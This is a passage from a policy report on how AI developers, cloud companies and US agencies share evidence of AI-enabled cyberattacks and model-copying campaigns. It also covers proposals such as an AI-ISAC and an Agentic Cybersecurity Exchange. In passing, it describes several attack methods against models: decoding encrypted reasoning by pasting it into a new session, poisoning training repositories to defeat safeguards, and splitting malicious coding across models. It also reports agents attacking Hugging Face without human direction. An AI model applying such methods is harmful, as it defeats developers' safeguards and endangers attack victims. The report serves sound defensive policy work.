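On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect this copying. The report is plausible because all three had publicly complained of copying in February, as Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, noted. Anthropic had also said that industry partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms had confirmed some of its attributions.

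Firmer evidence came in September, when *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported in CyberScoop that OpenAI had told the Forum and similar groups about an attempt to copy its models. OpenAI dated the first signs to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a limit on requests per account would not have caught them. The number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

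The operators wanted the reasoning that the model produces before it answers, which OpenAI sends out only in encrypted form. They copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to turn it back into plain words. OpenAI called the method novel and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness.

Anthropic's September report describes nearly the same method. Moonshot saved the reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to convert the reference back into text. DeepSeek did this too. OpenAI believes people working for Moonshot were behind the core activity in its own case, though it published no technical evidence for that.

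So two members of the Forum faced the same method in the same summer. A warning from one in June might have let the other fix the flaw before the attack grew. Neither company has said when it discovered the method or when it told the other. OpenAI's use of the word "novel" may mean it had no warning before July, or only that nobody had described the method in public.

The reported cooperation didn't stop the copying. Anthropic counted Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in the months after Bloomberg's story. The Forum may have helped its members detect more of the copying or recognise who was responsible, but none of them has published a case in which a signal from a rival led to a ban.

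The American government also wanted broader cooperation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that an April White House memo promised to share information with AI companies about foreign copying and to help them coordinate. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in a joint advisory that the copiers spread their requests across providers so that no single one would notice, and switched automatically to another route when blocked. The agencies urged companies to correlate activity across model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which are services that offer many developers' models through one account. Forum members can compare developers' records, but the aggregators aren't members.

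### Sharing as victims

Rival developers have clear reasons to cooperate here, since each loses money and part of its lead when another company copies its model. The evidence is in their own logs, so they don't need an injured customer's permission to share it. Publishing it also presents the developer as the victim, whereas Anthropic admitted in its report on GTG-1002 that spies had used its product.

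A developer also has a stake in its rivals' defences. Zhipu first tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards made the results poor. Its staff then turned to two models whose safeguards they judged weaker, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. They collected answers mainly from the other company's model and had Claude grade them, so Anthropic could see in its own logs that Zhipu was copying a competitor's model. If Anthropic had kept quiet, Zhipu could have continued and might eventually have released a better rival to Claude.

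When attackers use a model to break into a ministry, the harm falls mostly on people outside the AI industry. The developer's records of the attack may contain the ministry's passwords and documents, so sharing them carries legal risk. The ministry, its cloud provider and its security company usually need this evidence most, but the Forum's agreement doesn't give them access to it.

Developers sometimes share evidence when other people are the victims. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make portraits. Anthropic notified the companies behind the other models and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had passed their stores'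 reviews. It contacted the AI companies directly, so a developer may not need the Forum if it can identify an attacker's other models from its logs, but the Forum would be more useful when the developer can't.

Copying worries developers for more than commercial reasons. Meserole pointed out that it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use the copy freely once its makers release the files. Investigators would then face more attackers using capable models that leave no record with any developer. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it uses the copying to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. It has more reason to publicise these copying campaigns than campaigns in which it missed an intrusion.

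### The members' cloud businesses

The membership rules are written for companies with frontier models, but three of the six members (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also run the largest Western clouds. A company can also qualify by deploying models at scale, so a cloud platform that sells access to other developers' models could arguably qualify, though a firm that only rents out servers probably could not.

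It is harder to tell what Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute as cloud providers. A director at Amazon Web Services holds Amazon's seat on the Forum's board, so its cloud division does take part. Microsoft's seat belongs to its chief responsible AI officer, and Google's to a policy director at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The Forum's brief in May listed the member as Google DeepMind rather than Google. Board seats are a limited guide to who takes part in the exchange, though, because the Forum says the exchange brings together the technical teams who work on the risks.

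The Forum's descriptions of the agreement don't mention cloud telemetry, such as records of who rented a machine or which credentials they used. An address from a cloud provider's logs could count as a cyber-threat indicator if somebody used it to abuse an AI model, but records of an ordinary break-in at a cloud customer would fall outside the definition of a threat. Amazon could therefore be a full member without sharing anything like the evidence its threat intelligence team found in the FortiGate campaign.

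The limits on use also matter when information travels the other way. Suppose Anthropic sends the members an address from which someone has been manipulating Claude. Amazon could use it to check for abuse of its own models. It is less clear whether Amazon's security team could also search for the address in the logs of a hospital's cloud account, because the permitted uses are meant to make frontier AI safer. The search might still count as threat detection for security purposes, but the Forum's summary doesn't make this clear.

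This could matter even for the copying campaigns. Anthropic found that proxy services spread their traffic across its own service and third-party cloud platforms. When a customer uses Claude through a cloud company, that company has the sign-up and payment records, which may link fraudulent accounts to one another. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing indicators with cloud providers, but it didn't say whether they shared anything in return.

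### Who is missing

The federal agencies listed xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies had copied. xAI was not one of the Forum's six members in June, so at that point it was outside the exchange and would have learned what members shared only if somebody told it separately. Smaller developers are in the same position, and may have fewer people to investigate abuse. An attacker banned by the large companies can move to one of these smaller developers.

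Companies that release open-weight models can join the Forum, as Meta and OpenAI have. But an independent company that hosts such models for paying customers would struggle to meet the Forum's conditions if it neither develops nor deploys frontier models at scale. This leaves a gap, because the hosts hold the only record of the prompts apart from any the customers keep.

For cyber investigations, the most important developers missing from the Forum are Chinese. DeepSeek probably has logs from the FortiGate attacker and from the operator that Unit 42 described. But the Forum's members now treat DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as adversaries and use the Forum to defend against them. They seem very unlikely to invite DeepSeek to compare records of a criminal who used both its model and Claude. Cooperation against copying may therefore have made it harder to get evidence from Chinese developers.

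### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, a much wider group publicly endorsed sharing in an open letter, published by OpenAI, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months. *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* (Riley, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the signatories, along with security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, the identity provider Okta, and banks. Together, these companies hold nearly every kind of record an investigator might need.

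OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks security companies and their technology partners to share threat intelligence and tested playbooks, and asks governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing. The signatories make a weaker request of frontier AI companies, asking them to give governments, security partners and open-source maintainers their tools and playbooks, along with "credible threat assessments". Such assessments need not contain any addresses or account identifiers. Anthropic's public report on GTG-1002 would arguably have met this request, although critics complained that it gave defenders nothing to search for.

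The signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and specified no investments, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter doesn't name a body that would receive the information or a format for sending it, and a company that signed could share nothing without breaking any agreement.

The letter came out the day after OpenAI published its technical report on an incident of its own. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*, about 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI concluded that capable agents can reach other companies' systems without human direction. One of the letter's requests is that frontier AI companies make agents' identities traceable. This would help a victim identify whose agent had entered its network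 and which company to call. It would be less useful against criminals, who have a strong reason to remove the identification.

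## United States law and government bodies for sharing threat information

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its exchange narrow partly because rivals who share information risk breaking competition law. American banks, utilities and security companies face the same risk, and Congress addressed it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act is still the main legal protection for American companies that share evidence of attacks, but since September 2025 it has stayed in force only through short extensions. Over the same period, the Trump administration has planned or set up several new bodies for AI and security.

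### What the 2015 Act allows

Suppose an AI developer in California finds that somebody has used its model to break into a bank in Ohio. Its logs contain the attacker's exploit code, the address of a relay machine, a bank employee's password and the attacker's payment details. The developer wants to tell the bank, two rival developers and the government. Its lawyers worry that a customer will sue over the disclosure, or that the authorities will treat the talks with rivals as collusion.

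The Act deals with both worries. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, despite any other law. Competitors who exchange indicators for that purpose, or help one another investigate an attack, do not violate antitrust law. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing that followed the rules.

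The main rule is that, before sharing, a company must remove any information it knows to be personal information about a specific individual and not directly related to the threat. The attacker's payment details are directly related. The employee's password probably is too when the developer writes to the bank, because the bank needs to know which account to lock. The rival developers have no use for it. The rule covers only individuals, so the developer could legally name the bank.

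Recipients must also obey any lawful restriction the sender places on an indicator, which gives some legal weight to markings like TLP:AMBER that otherwise depend on trust. They may use the indicator to protect their own systems, or somebody else's with written consent. Amazon could therefore search a hospital's cloud account for an address it had received from another AI developer if the hospital agreed in writing and the sender had not prohibited such searches.

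The Act leaves some obstacles to sharing in place. It does not override contracts, so a developer that has promised a customer confidentiality must still keep that promise. Its antitrust exemption does not cover boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, so the Forum still has reason to be cautious about both. The Act also does not require anyone to share information, even to warn the victim of an attack.

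A company that shares threat information with the government generally also has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to keep its protection from lawsuits. Agencies may not use what they receive to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they can use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

### Whether prompts and model logs count

The Act protects only the sharing of indicators and defensive measures, and Congress wrote the definitions long before attackers used AI models. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as malicious reconnaissance, a way of exploiting a security flaw, or the harm an incident caused. A catch-all covers any other attribute of a threat, provided that no other law forbids disclosing it.

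The definition covers any kind of record, so the most revealing prompts probably qualify. For example, a request for code to exploit a flaw in the bank's server describes a way of exploiting that flaw. The definition also covers descriptions of stolen data, such as the summaries Claude wrote when it sorted the data GTG-1002 had taken.

A complete log is less certain to qualify, because most of it may not be "necessary" to describe a threat. For example, the owner's ordinary requests in the log of a stolen key would not qualify.

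Weak signals are harder still because, as in the earlier calculation, an attacker who divides the work between developers can look to each of them like a slightly busy security tester. A developer that shared the records of every such customer would mostly be sharing data about people who posed no threat. The definition includes unusual communications that only "appear" to be gathering technical information about a weakness, so a court might accept some of these records, but a cautious lawyer would probably not rely on that.

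The Act may not cover some copying of AI models, because its definition of a threat excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Asking a model ordinary questions from thousands of accounts under false names may be only such a violation, although business customers' contracts might not count as consumer terms. The trick that got OpenAI's model to reveal its encrypted reasoning looks more like an attack on confidential information. Anthropic's warnings about the Chinese dating apps probably fall outside the Act, since the studio deceived people rather than breaking into computers. Anthropic could still send such warnings where other laws allow it, but without the Act's protection.

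Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but that Congress should add others, such as a definition of distillation attacks. If he is right, AI developers' work together against the copying of their models, which is their best-documented cooperation, is also among the least protected by the law.

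### A law on short extensions

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it through temporary funding bills, with further brief lapses between some of them. During a lapse, companies can still share threat information, but without the antitrust exemption or the guarantee that courts will dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing.

The latest extension of the Act runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another funding bill that would extend it to 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Act will lapse again unless Congress passes that bill or something similar in time.

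Few people in Washington seem to oppose the Act itself. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted the same extension in the annual defence bill.

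Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the responsible Senate committee, is the obstacle to a long renewal. He will support one only with an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tried to influence the moderation of online posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which is often called "CISA 2015". Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to lead the committee. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027.

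The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting. That could matter more for AI than for banking, because AI developers are still working out what to share, while established groups can rely on existing habits and agreements.

### The AI-ISAC and its two possible aims

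In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). DHS was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Existing ISACs each serve an industry, so this would be the first focused on a technology.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies, with no timeline for the plan, when Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, spoke at an industry event. Andersen said the government wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel a need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. The concern was reasonable, but the Forum's members had signed their own agreement four months before the Action Plan came out. Andersen has since become CISA's acting director, and there is no sign that the centre has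 opened.

The government has not published a list of intended members either. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses. The centre's membership should depend on which of two problems it is meant to solve.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose an AI-ISAC that would link the leading developers with national security agencies to protect AI companies and their models from attack. They are worried about attackers who tamper with a model so that it misbehaves in ways its developer doesn't notice. They give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories on which DeepSeek trained its R1 model, allowing users to get past the model's safeguards. In such a case, other developers who train on the same repositories need the planted text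 as evidence.

The other problem is detecting when people use AI to attack somebody else. In the FortiGate campaign, the evidence was in the AI developers' logs and on the attacker's server, but firewall owners around the world needed it. An AI-ISAC made up of developers and security agencies could hold all the developers' evidence and still be unable to reach most of the victims.

The Action Plan's phrase "AI-security threat information" could mean information about threats to AI systems or about threats that use AI. Cybersecurity Dive's examples of what the centre might warn about include both flaws in AI models, which concern the AI companies' own products, and autonomous malware, which can hit anyone. The two also overlap, as when the criminal GTG-50020 used AI to attack AI companies.

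Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, distinguish "AI-specific" from "AI-enabled" threats and recommend dedicated channels for both. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what would most improve AI security. Sharing information and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The sample is small, but the ranking suggests people in the field do not consider the existing channels good enough.

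### Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has since created two other bodies. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power systems and hospitals. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Both bodies bring together officials from several departments and deal with AI companies, but they have different leaders and jobs.

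| | Gold Eagle | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 July 2026 | 4 October 2026 |
| Led by | The Treasury | Jay Clayton, who reports to Trump and his chief of staff |
| Government members | Treasury, DHS through CISA, the Department of War (the Pentagon) | Include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer |
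| Outside participants | AI developers, open-source software groups, infrastructure operators | None named; it will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, and consumer and religious groups |
| Main job | Collecting software flaws and getting them fixed | Coordinating federal policy on AI |

*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) lists the task force's members and describes its responsibilities, but does not suggest that companies will exchange evidence there. Clayton will lead broad discussions of technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

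Gold Eagle does handle reports from companies about software flaws. AI models now find these flaws in large numbers, and several companies may find the same one. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, the system gathers the reports, removes duplicates and ranks them. It sends selected ones to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University where the person who found a flaw and the maker of the software can arrange a fix before publishing the flaw. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the developers of some open-source AI models also take part, but that the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them.

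A report of this kind describes a flaw in a product without identifying who has used it or against whom, so it does little to connect one victim with another. Gold Eagle would have had very little to work on in most of the campaigns described so far, because the attackers relied mainly on weak passwords, stolen credentials or phishing. GTG-1002 exploited a software flaw in one of its attacks. If other organisations' software had the same flaw, Gold Eagle might have helped to get it fixed, but it would not have shown that 30 organisations had the same attacker.

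Published descriptions of Gold Eagle concentrate on flaws, but the White House also says it will give defenders "actionable threat and remediation information", so it may later handle evidence of attacks too.

There is a good case for starting with software flaws. Officials fear that attackers will use the new AI models to find flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and energy companies. Repairing a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, even against attackers who use open-weight models. The government could also set up Gold Eagle with its existing powers and funds, without waiting for Congress. Companies join voluntarily.

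Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that some commentators question the choice of the Treasury, since neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its main areas of expertise. It is also unclear how the clearinghouse will fit with existing bodies such as FS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for financial companies.

K&L Gates also cautions that a company sending a report through a university-run platform should not assume that this counts as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 Act. As of late July, the government had published no guidance on the point. The choice of platform may still reassure companies, because the research centre that runs it must stay independent and generally cannot compete with private industry.

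### CISA's absence from the task force

CISA helps run Gold Eagle but is not a named member of the Super Intelligence Force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' view that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA already manages the government's relations with eight sectors of critical infrastructure, so it knows many of the people the task force would need to reach.

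A developer that sent evidence of an attack straight to Clayton's staff might also lose the Act's protection from lawsuits, since it would not have used the DHS process. It might lose the assurance that agencies won't use the evidence against it, too. That assurance matters to a developer reporting that criminals misused its model, because the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the task force, can sue companies over how they treat customers and their data.

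Many of the critics are just as worried about CISA itself. It has lost about a third of its staff during Trump's second term, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*, and his 2027 budget would cut more than $700 million. In April, Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee that the administration had also shut down mechanisms for working with industry. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Daniel said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but currently lacked "the bench strength" to do so. He later told Roll Call that CISA was also sending out fewer alerts.

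Republicans defend the cuts by arguing that CISA's work against election disinformation singled out conservatives. The administration can also point out that the task force deals with policy, while the technical work happens in Gold Eagle, where CISA has a place. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, has promised to revitalise the agency. In July his department introduced ANCHOR-CI, a programme that lets CISA quickly call companies together about a new threat. It replaces an older arrangement that the administration had scrapped.

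This defence is weaker because the task force is meant to do more than policy work. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that Trump, in announcing the task force, said it would coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations and AI companies. CISA already does something close to this, so an operator with evidence of an attack could reasonably wonder whether to call CISA or the task force.

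### The case for an AI threat fusion centre

American agencies use the term "fusion centre" for an office where several organisations combine what they know about a threat. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for one dedicated to AI. Her main example is a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after somebody found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow, and the government let it restore the models on 30 June. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went because they had no routine way to establish the facts together.

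She argues that developers need what intelligence agencies know about hostile states and terrorists, but that this knowledge is highly classified. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers.

A centre like this could help with the part of a campaign that companies find hardest to investigate. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to China partly because the group's infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier groups. An intelligence agency might have been able to identify others who had used the same machines, and Anthropic could then have searched its logs for them.

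Hersman is most concerned about biological weapons, which she thinks have the worst gap in information sharing, with hardly any arrangements in place. She thinks the arrangements for cyberattacks are already fairly well developed, at least for unclassified material, so a centre built on her reasoning might spend little time on intrusions. Secrecy would also make the centre less useful to victims, since a chemical company in Germany could not receive a classified warning unless somebody first removed the secret parts.

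The centre would also need the developers' trust, and Hersman acknowledges there is little of it. A company that has just withdrawn its best models on the government's orders may hesitate to hand over evidence of how people misuse them. Hersman thinks the lack of trust is a reason to build the centre before the next crisis, but it could also mean that developers would share only what they had to.

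### AI as critical infrastructure

Another proposal would bring AI developers and data centre operators into the government's system for protecting essential services. The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and in an August 2026 report the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that AI should become the 17th, with CISA as its lead agency. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the sector would include the leading models, data centres, AI chips and the platforms that serve models to customers.

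Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue in their report that many other sectors now depend on a handful of models, so a single attack on AI could spread to all of them. Iranian drones have already attacked some of Amazon's data centres. Designation would give the companies access to often free government services, including real-time threat intelligence and help responding to incidents.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the leading AI models to count as critical infrastructure one day, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. But he predicts a fight over which department would be in charge, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. He has seen similar efforts to designate the space industry stall when agencies could not agree. He also notes that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual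 companies to existing sectors, which could bring in OpenAI or a data centre operator without creating a new sector.

Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects developers and data centre operators to be designated eventually. But he cautions that the existing sectors vary widely in how well they function, so telling AI companies to work like the others would not mean much. CISA is moving away from broad sectors. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Andersen wants to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

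Designation would mainly help protect AI companies from attack, and most of the information would flow from the government to them. Under the 2015 Act, they could still choose not to share evidence of attacks on other people. But designation could put developers and data centre operators in regular contact with the banks, hospitals and utilities that attackers target. Data centre operators would be useful participants because the company that rents out the machines may be the only one that can identify an attacker running an open-weight model on them.

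## The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange: a proposal to pool signals

In May 2026 the think tank IAPS proposed the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) to fill a gap left by existing bodies. Gold Eagle collects software flaws, the Frontier Model Forum shares mainly among its members, and an ISAC serves one industry. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI developers and cloud companies to send the exchange small pieces of evidence, called signals, such as an attacker's address or an odd pattern of requests. The exchange would look for campaigns that no single company could recognise.

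### What the exchange would do

The IAPS proposal gives the exchange three functions: collect, communicate and act. The exchange would collect signals from members and outside partners and analyse them together. It would communicate by issuing alerts, taking in reports from governments, and passing indicators to the companies at risk and to existing bodies such as the ISACs. It would act by coordinating members' responses, for instance when several of them must close one attacker's accounts at the same time. The proposal leaves the details of this last function to later research but recommends that the exchange have room for it from the start.

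In the FortiGate campaign, Amazon found the attacker's server and two of its addresses. Through an exchange, Amazon could have sent those addresses to every member AI developer. A developer with a matching account might then have found the request that contained a victim's whole network layout, and the exchange could have passed the victim's name to a national response team. This would have worked only if the developer with the matching account was a member.

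Members of the exchange would work mostly for other people's benefit, under a public-security mandate to protect anyone AI agents might attack. Banks in an ISAC, by contrast, share warnings to protect themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that AI developers and cloud companies owe this to the public because they can see attacks at the source. They doubt that goodwill alone would keep the exchange to its purpose, so they suggest that industry run it while one or more governments pay for it and write the public duty into the contract. The United States is their first choice of sponsor because it hosts many of the largest AI and cloud companies. But American funding for cybersecurity programmes is uncertain, and they also mention a trusted middle-sized power or a group of governments.

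The exchange would be global because attackers and the companies they use are in many countries. It could take one of these forms:

- A centralised exchange would put all the analysis in one place. This gives it the widest view and one voice for warnings, but a single legal or political dispute could stop it.
- A federated network would have regional or sectoral nodes under a central analytical body.
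- Separate national or regional exchanges would coordinate through common standards, as national response teams do. They would be the easiest to set up politically, and the likeliest to miss a campaign that crosses borders.

The federated network looks the most workable, since a European node could keep Europeans' data in Europe and share only its findings. But if a campaign is split between nodes, they have to exchange enough detail to connect its parts.

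IAPS would limit the exchange to attacks by AI agents, to concentrate its money and specialists on one threat. But a bank that finds an intruder usually can't tell whether an agent or a person issued the commands, and IAPS lists telling the two apart among the open questions in the field. The exchange would probably have to accept evidence of intrusions in general and work out afterwards which ones involved AI.

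### Who would have to belong

The exchange needs the developers of the strongest models because attackers use those models for the hardest steps. It also needs smaller developers, because an attacker can use their models for the easier steps or switch to them after a ban. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between Claude 3 Opus and an open-weight Llama model. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked alone.

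Cloud providers could notice large amounts of malicious computing, including on machines where a customer runs an open-weight model, and switch those machines off. Companies that resell access to many developers' models would also be useful, although IAPS doesn't single them out.

National response teams and ISACs would be partners rather than members. They would send evidence from victims to the exchange and pass its warnings back. A hospital or a water utility could therefore get a warning without joining the exchange or knowing about it.

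IAPS points to the financial sector's ISAC, which has members from more than seventy countries, as evidence that global membership is possible. Its members are banks and similar firms with a common enemy. AI developers are more divided, because the largest American companies accuse several Chinese ones of stealing from them.

Each new member brings more evidence but makes the others more careful about what they share. A company that would tell four trusted rivals about an embarrassing misuse of its model may not tell a hundred strangers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest dividing members into tiers, as the financial sector's ISAC did. It created an inner group for the largest institutions, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, which was small enough to work with US Cyber Command on disrupting attacks.

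In an AI exchange, the inner tier might compare records of particular accounts, while the outer tier would receive finished alerts. The drawback is that small developers would be the last to hear about attackers, who may turn to them first after being banned elsewhere. Chinese developers would probably be left out of an inner tier dominated by American companies, but they might answer a narrow question, such as whether a given address had used their service.

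### The Global Signal Exchange

IAPS modelled its proposal on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools signals about scams. Google announced the exchange in October 2024, with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation as partners (Storey and Zebarjadi, 2024, *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud*). Google first contributed more than 100,000 web addresses of dishonest online shops. The DNS Research Federation already had a database of over 40 million signals. In January 2025 the project became a British non-profit owned by Oxford Information Labs, a research company.

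The Global Signal Exchange has grown quickly. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025) reported 135 million signals in March 2025, and the exchange had 380 million by September, when Singapore became the first government to join. IAPS's May 2026 report gave a figure of over 700 million, but that was probably out of date, since PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* reported 1.2 billion in June. Cifas (2026), a British fraud prevention service, reported 1.3 billion "data points" when it joined in July.

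The number of signals is a poor measure of how many scams the exchange has stopped, because a single gang can register thousands of domains and a new partner can add an entire database at once. IAPS also reports that about 60% of the shared signals were new to the organisations that received them, which is better evidence. It means the members had been seeing different parts of the problem, like the security vendors studied by Suarez-Roman and colleagues.

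*Confronting Scams at Scale* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) describes a platform that received a handful of signals and checked which of its own accounts shared the same infrastructure. The search uncovered a network of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and thousands of cloned websites. Emily and Lucien Taylor founded the exchange, so they had reason to choose a favorable example. Still, an AI developer could run the same kind of search with one address from another developer.

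Members must be accredited, and each decides what to share and with whom. A bank can begin by sharing dangerous web addresses with a few partners. Most members pay, but national police forces get the service free.

Some of the exchange's difficulties would probably recur with AI. Hosting companies, domain registrars and telecoms firms have been slower to take part than technology companies, according to Taylor and Taylor, and an exchange for AI attacks would badly need hosting companies. PPC Land cites a survey of 37 platforms for fighting fraud jointly, most of which still operate within one country, even though 91% of the sector's leaders consider sharing across borders essential. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* found the field "bustling with activity", but none of the many platforms had all the information needed to detect fraud. A new exchange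 for AI attacks could likewise become another platform with only part of the information.

### The electricity sector's sensors

Members of the Global Signal Exchange choose each thing they share, whereas American electricity companies share data automatically through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). A participating utility installs a device just outside its firewall, where its network meets the internet. According to the trade publication Municipal InfoNet, the device encrypts the data it collects and sends it to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre whose analysts look for threats. The electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, runs the programme with the Department of Energy. CRISP is a paid service that oil and gas companies can also join (E-ISAC, 2026).

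CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, according to a Department of Energy figure cited by IAPS. Ball (2025) told a House committee that CRISP participants served more than 90% of American customers. The figures are not directly comparable, but both suggest that most of an industry will accept automatic sharing under the right conditions.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two ways to copy the idea. Members could put sensors at the gateways through which customers' requests reach their models, to detect signs of an attacking agent, such as an unusual sequence of tools. Or they could run a network of honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract intruders, and send the results to a central team.

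### Why conversations are different

Sensors like CRISP's seem unlikely to work on conversations with a model. A utility that installs the device lets a laboratory watch the utility's own traffic for its own protection, whereas an AI developer would be letting somebody watch its customers. Almost none of those customers are attackers, and they may have been discussing an illness, a lawsuit or an unreleased product. IAPS thinks such concerns are surmountable, citing CRISP's "significant success and global membership", but the coverage figures are for North America, and the programme has never had to handle millions of strangers' private conversations.

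The sensors could leave out the text and record only the timing of requests and the tools an agent used. That would protect customers much better, but it would also discard what distinguishes an attacker from a security tester, because the two often use the same tools in the same order.

The Global Signal Exchange is a better model for some of the evidence. Its signals are mostly web domains, internet addresses and email addresses. A scammer's website is already public, so sharing its address doesn't expose any customer's secrets. AI developers have similar evidence. Anthropic's September report included attackers' addresses and the Telegram groups to which they sent stolen data, and other members could search for those without seeing any prompts.

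The prompts themselves are harder to share, but a developer can read its own suspicious conversations and send out only a conclusion, such as "the account using this address was planning to break into this port authority". The other members would have to trust the developer's reading, but that seems an acceptable drawback because the conversation may also contain the port authority's passwords.

IAPS recommends research into the minimum that members would have to share for detection to work. That minimum may vary a lot between types of campaign. GTG-1002 was detected without any sharing, while detecting a campaign spread thinly over five developers might require a lot.

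### A standard for alerts

The exchange could warn only organisations that it or its partners can reach. Many small organisations belong to no sharing scheme because joining takes money and staff. IAPS therefore proposes that AI developers also publish their alerts in a common format.

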